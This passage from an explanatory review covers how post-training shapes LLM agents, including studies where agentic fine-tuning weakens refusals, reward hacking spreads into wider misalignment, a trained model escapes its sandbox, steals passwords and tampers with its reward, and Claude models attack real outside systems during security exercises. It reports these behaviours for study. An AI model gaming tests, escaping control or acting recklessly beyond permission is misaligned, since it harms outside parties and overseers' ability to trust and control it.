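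Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the numbers of attempts they used are practical. By that standard, the artificial programming problems show a new ability, since the original model would not have produced a solution in a practical number of attempts, whereas the mathematics results mostly show better reliability.

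### What changes in long tasks

An agent needs many good actions in a row, so reliability at each step can make the difference between solving a task and practically never solving it. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether this changes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Both started from models with some post-training, so "original model" below doesn't mean a base model.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model questions that require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the model must first find out who directed the film. The original model solved 77 of 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, and after supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems it solved 73.

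The gain from reinforcement learning is small. The trained model solved five questions that the original hadn't and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised fine-tuning, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time.

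Zhai and colleagues conclude that the model benefited from exploring for itself. Another possible reason is that they built the supervised fine-tuning examples from notes on which paragraphs contained the answer. The demonstrator had information about where to look that the model lacked, which is the situation that causes self-delusion.

In the second experiment, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead however many attempts both models had. Their advantage shrank or reversed when each attempt allowed only a few steps. To find out why, the researchers put both versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and compared their next actions. They used a programming task, where tests can score each version of the code, and a simple game of crossing a frozen lake, where a computer can calculate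 the exact value of each move.

The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8 percent of situations in the programming task and 42.8 percent in the game. But when the experimenters inserted a mistake just before the model took over, it chose the better action in 67.3 and 65.7 percent. It also finished more often from those situations, succeeding 38.5 percent of the time in the programming task, compared with 22.9 percent for the original model.

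So reinforcement learning mainly taught these agents to recover from errors. This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that base models seldom follow a failed test with another valid edit. It also fits the earlier results on self-conditioning, in which errors in the text led to more errors unless the model had learned to avoid this.

Small changes at each step can add up to a large change over a run. On a set of command-line tasks, the original model had an average log-loss of 12.2 on the trained agent's actions and 10.25 on its own, so it was about seven times less likely to produce a typical action of the trained agent than one of its own. Over 30 actions, that becomes a factor of about 10^25. This exaggerates the change in ability, because many differently worded commands do the same thing, but it shows how a model can have almost no chance of producing a run even when it gives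 each step a plausible probability.

An agent that is good at recovering from mistakes can repair a bad edit, but it can't restore a database after deleting the only copy. During training on the programming task, the reward for complete runs rose while the average quality of single steps fell. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent by its success rate when its actions are irreversible. They found that varying the number of steps allowed during training reduced the problem.

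Trained agents are now far more competent than the base models that Qin and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed about 92 percent of Liu and Han's 436 software bugs using only a shell. But its base model is probably also much stronger, so post-training accounts for only part of the gap.

### Acting well and predicting badly

A trained agent predicts other people's text less well than its base model does. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting all kinds of text, including conversations with chat assistants. They remained worse after both versions were trained further on the text in question, so a superficial change of style doesn't fully explain the loss.

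The trained models were very good at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with below 0.7 for the base models.

The fine-tuned models' answers to the same prompt also resembled one another. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word phrase for a prompt appeared in 60 of the 100 answers. When asked to compare two programming languages, a fine-tuned model wrote many different sentences but repeated the same long phrases in the same order. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans. The base models' answers lacked this shared structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make the overall variety of wording similar.

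They suggest that an agent has to be able to predict its own actions. In the first section's example, an accurate predictor gives up in one run in ten, as the programmers do. A plan that begins with finding the right file is of little use if the agent may give up at the next step. If the agent always goes on to read the failing test, it can plan later steps that depend on having read it. On this view, anchor spans work like an outline, because they bring the text back to points from which the model can continue reliably.

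The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it. Simple optimisation would also make answers more alike. If training maximises a reward r and penalises divergence from the base model β with strength λ, the best possible policy is

π(answer) ∝ β(answer) × exp(r(answer) / λ)

If the base model finds two answers equally likely, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, fine-tuning with a λ of 0.2 makes the first 148 times as likely as the second. Fine-tuning concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers whether or not the model needs to plan around them. Li and colleagues argue that any model of limited size must face some trade-off between predicting and acting, but they tested only models from 2024 and earlier.

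After fine-tuning, the probabilities in the agent's loop mostly describe the agent and are a poor guide to how often people would take the same action. The demonstrators' safety record therefore no longer provides even the loose bound on harm that it gave for an imitator.

### Refusals before and after agent training

Post-training is also the main way developers make a loop safer. In Rivera and colleagues' war game, the post-trained models launched far fewer nuclear attacks than GPT-4-Base. Preference training can make refusal the normal response to a harmful request, whereas a base model refuses only if refusal is a likely continuation of the text.

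Later training can undo this even if nobody intends it to. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned chat models on examples of agents carrying out ordinary web and programming tasks. They then tested the models on separate sets of ordinary and harmful tasks. These are the web results in percent, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
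|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |

After fine-tuning, all three models completed many more harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen neither refused nor completed about 83 percent of the harmful tasks, so it had mostly been failing at them. It therefore completed more because it became more competent. Llama's completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 38 percentage points and its refusal rate fell by 24, so the drop in refusals can explain at most about two thirds of the increase.

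The programming tests give clearer evidence that fine-tuning weakened restraint, because refusals fell in all five models that Hahm and colleagues tested. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, refusals fell from 20 to 3 percent, and the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 50 to 78 percent.

The training examples contained only ordinary tasks, so the agents in them never had a reason to refuse. A model that imitates those examples accurately will start work on any task it receives. But the fine-tuned Llama could still refuse. When the researchers began its replies with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its completion rate on ordinary ones fell from 22 to 10 percent. An automatic search for better opening phrases restored many refusals with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

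Removing harmful examples from the training data isn't enough to prevent such effects. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models trained on runs by an agent that had been told to misbehave became misaligned even when the harmful actions had been deleted from those runs. When the agents had no such instructions, the outcome depended on which model had produced the runs. The choice or order of the remaining actions may cause the misalignment, but the paper doesn't establish this.

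### When cheating earns the reward

Reinforcement learning can weaken restraint more directly, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a model attempts a programming task honestly 99 percent of the time and tampers with the tests 1 percent of the time. Honest attempts pass one time in ten, and tampering always passes. Each round of retraining on the successful attempts multiplies the odds of tampering by ten, so the model tampers in 9 percent of attempts after one round, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. A scaffold that keeps only successful attempts applies this selection once, whereas training applies it repeatedly and stores the result in the weights.

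MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming, though nobody had trained them to do so. One possible explanation is that a model plays characters, so training that makes cheating more likely may also make the kind of character who cheats more likely. Such a character would behave badly elsewhere too.

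Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models could use any of three cheats to pass programming tasks. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats.

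All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the cheats were in the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents. On several tests of wider misalignment, the Olmo models that learned from documents gave misaligned responses 6 to 13 percent of the time on average. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65 percent of the time. Some models also became more misaligned from the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, and one became slightly more misaligned even when the cheats were disabled. The effect therefore isn't unique to Anthropic's models, but its strength depends on details that nobody has yet identified.

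Telling models that cheating is harmless doesn't seem to prevent the wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B still developed it after training on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

In the largest experiment so far, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

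The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself or pursuing reward beyond the current task, which makes its goals narrower than those of rogue AIs in fiction. But the model appeared well behaved whenever there was no obvious grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The model was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It wasn't told in the prompt which systems it was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and didn't have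 the safeguards that normally block such activity.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet, but stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

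Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 record with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

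A search of about 141,000 transcripts found six of the seven runs. Such behaviour was rare in the transcripts because the situation that led to it was rare. When Anthropic built a similar exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third of runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in 12 percent. The real-world rates may be lower, because in every harmful run the model had correctly written that at least part of the environment was fake.

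Training also seems to have helped. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. During Opus 5's reinforcement learning, the average fell from 4.4 to 1.7, and adding more training tasks about good conduct lowered such scores further. In another set of simulations, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its restricted environment in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an agent more careful or more reckless, depending on what it rewards.

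### Why this says little about the plain loop

These incidents are poor evidence about what a base model would do in a plain loop. The models kept working for many hours and found ways around obstacles, which is what training on task outcomes teaches. Base models often stop making progress within 30 steps, so a base model would probably have failed long before reaching another company's database.

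The willingness to attack may also come from training. In a simplified simulation of another real incident, none of eight released Claude models attacked an outside company, while a version that had learned to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. Anthropic didn't find a definite cause for the incidents, but it suspects that such behaviour comes mainly from training that rewards cheating. Base models haven't had such training, because they are never rewarded for passing tests.

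We can't conclude that a base model would have been safer, because it also lacks training in refusing or in checking what it is allowed to attack. The prompt described a hacking exercise, and a base model might well have continued the record as an attacker would. Careful security testers check the limits of their permission, but whether the loop imitates them depends on the text.

To separate these effects, somebody would have to run a base model and its post-trained version through the same exercise. A related comparison exists for cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, cheating at tasks increased more from the base model to the post-trained one than any other kind of misbehaviour the company measured.
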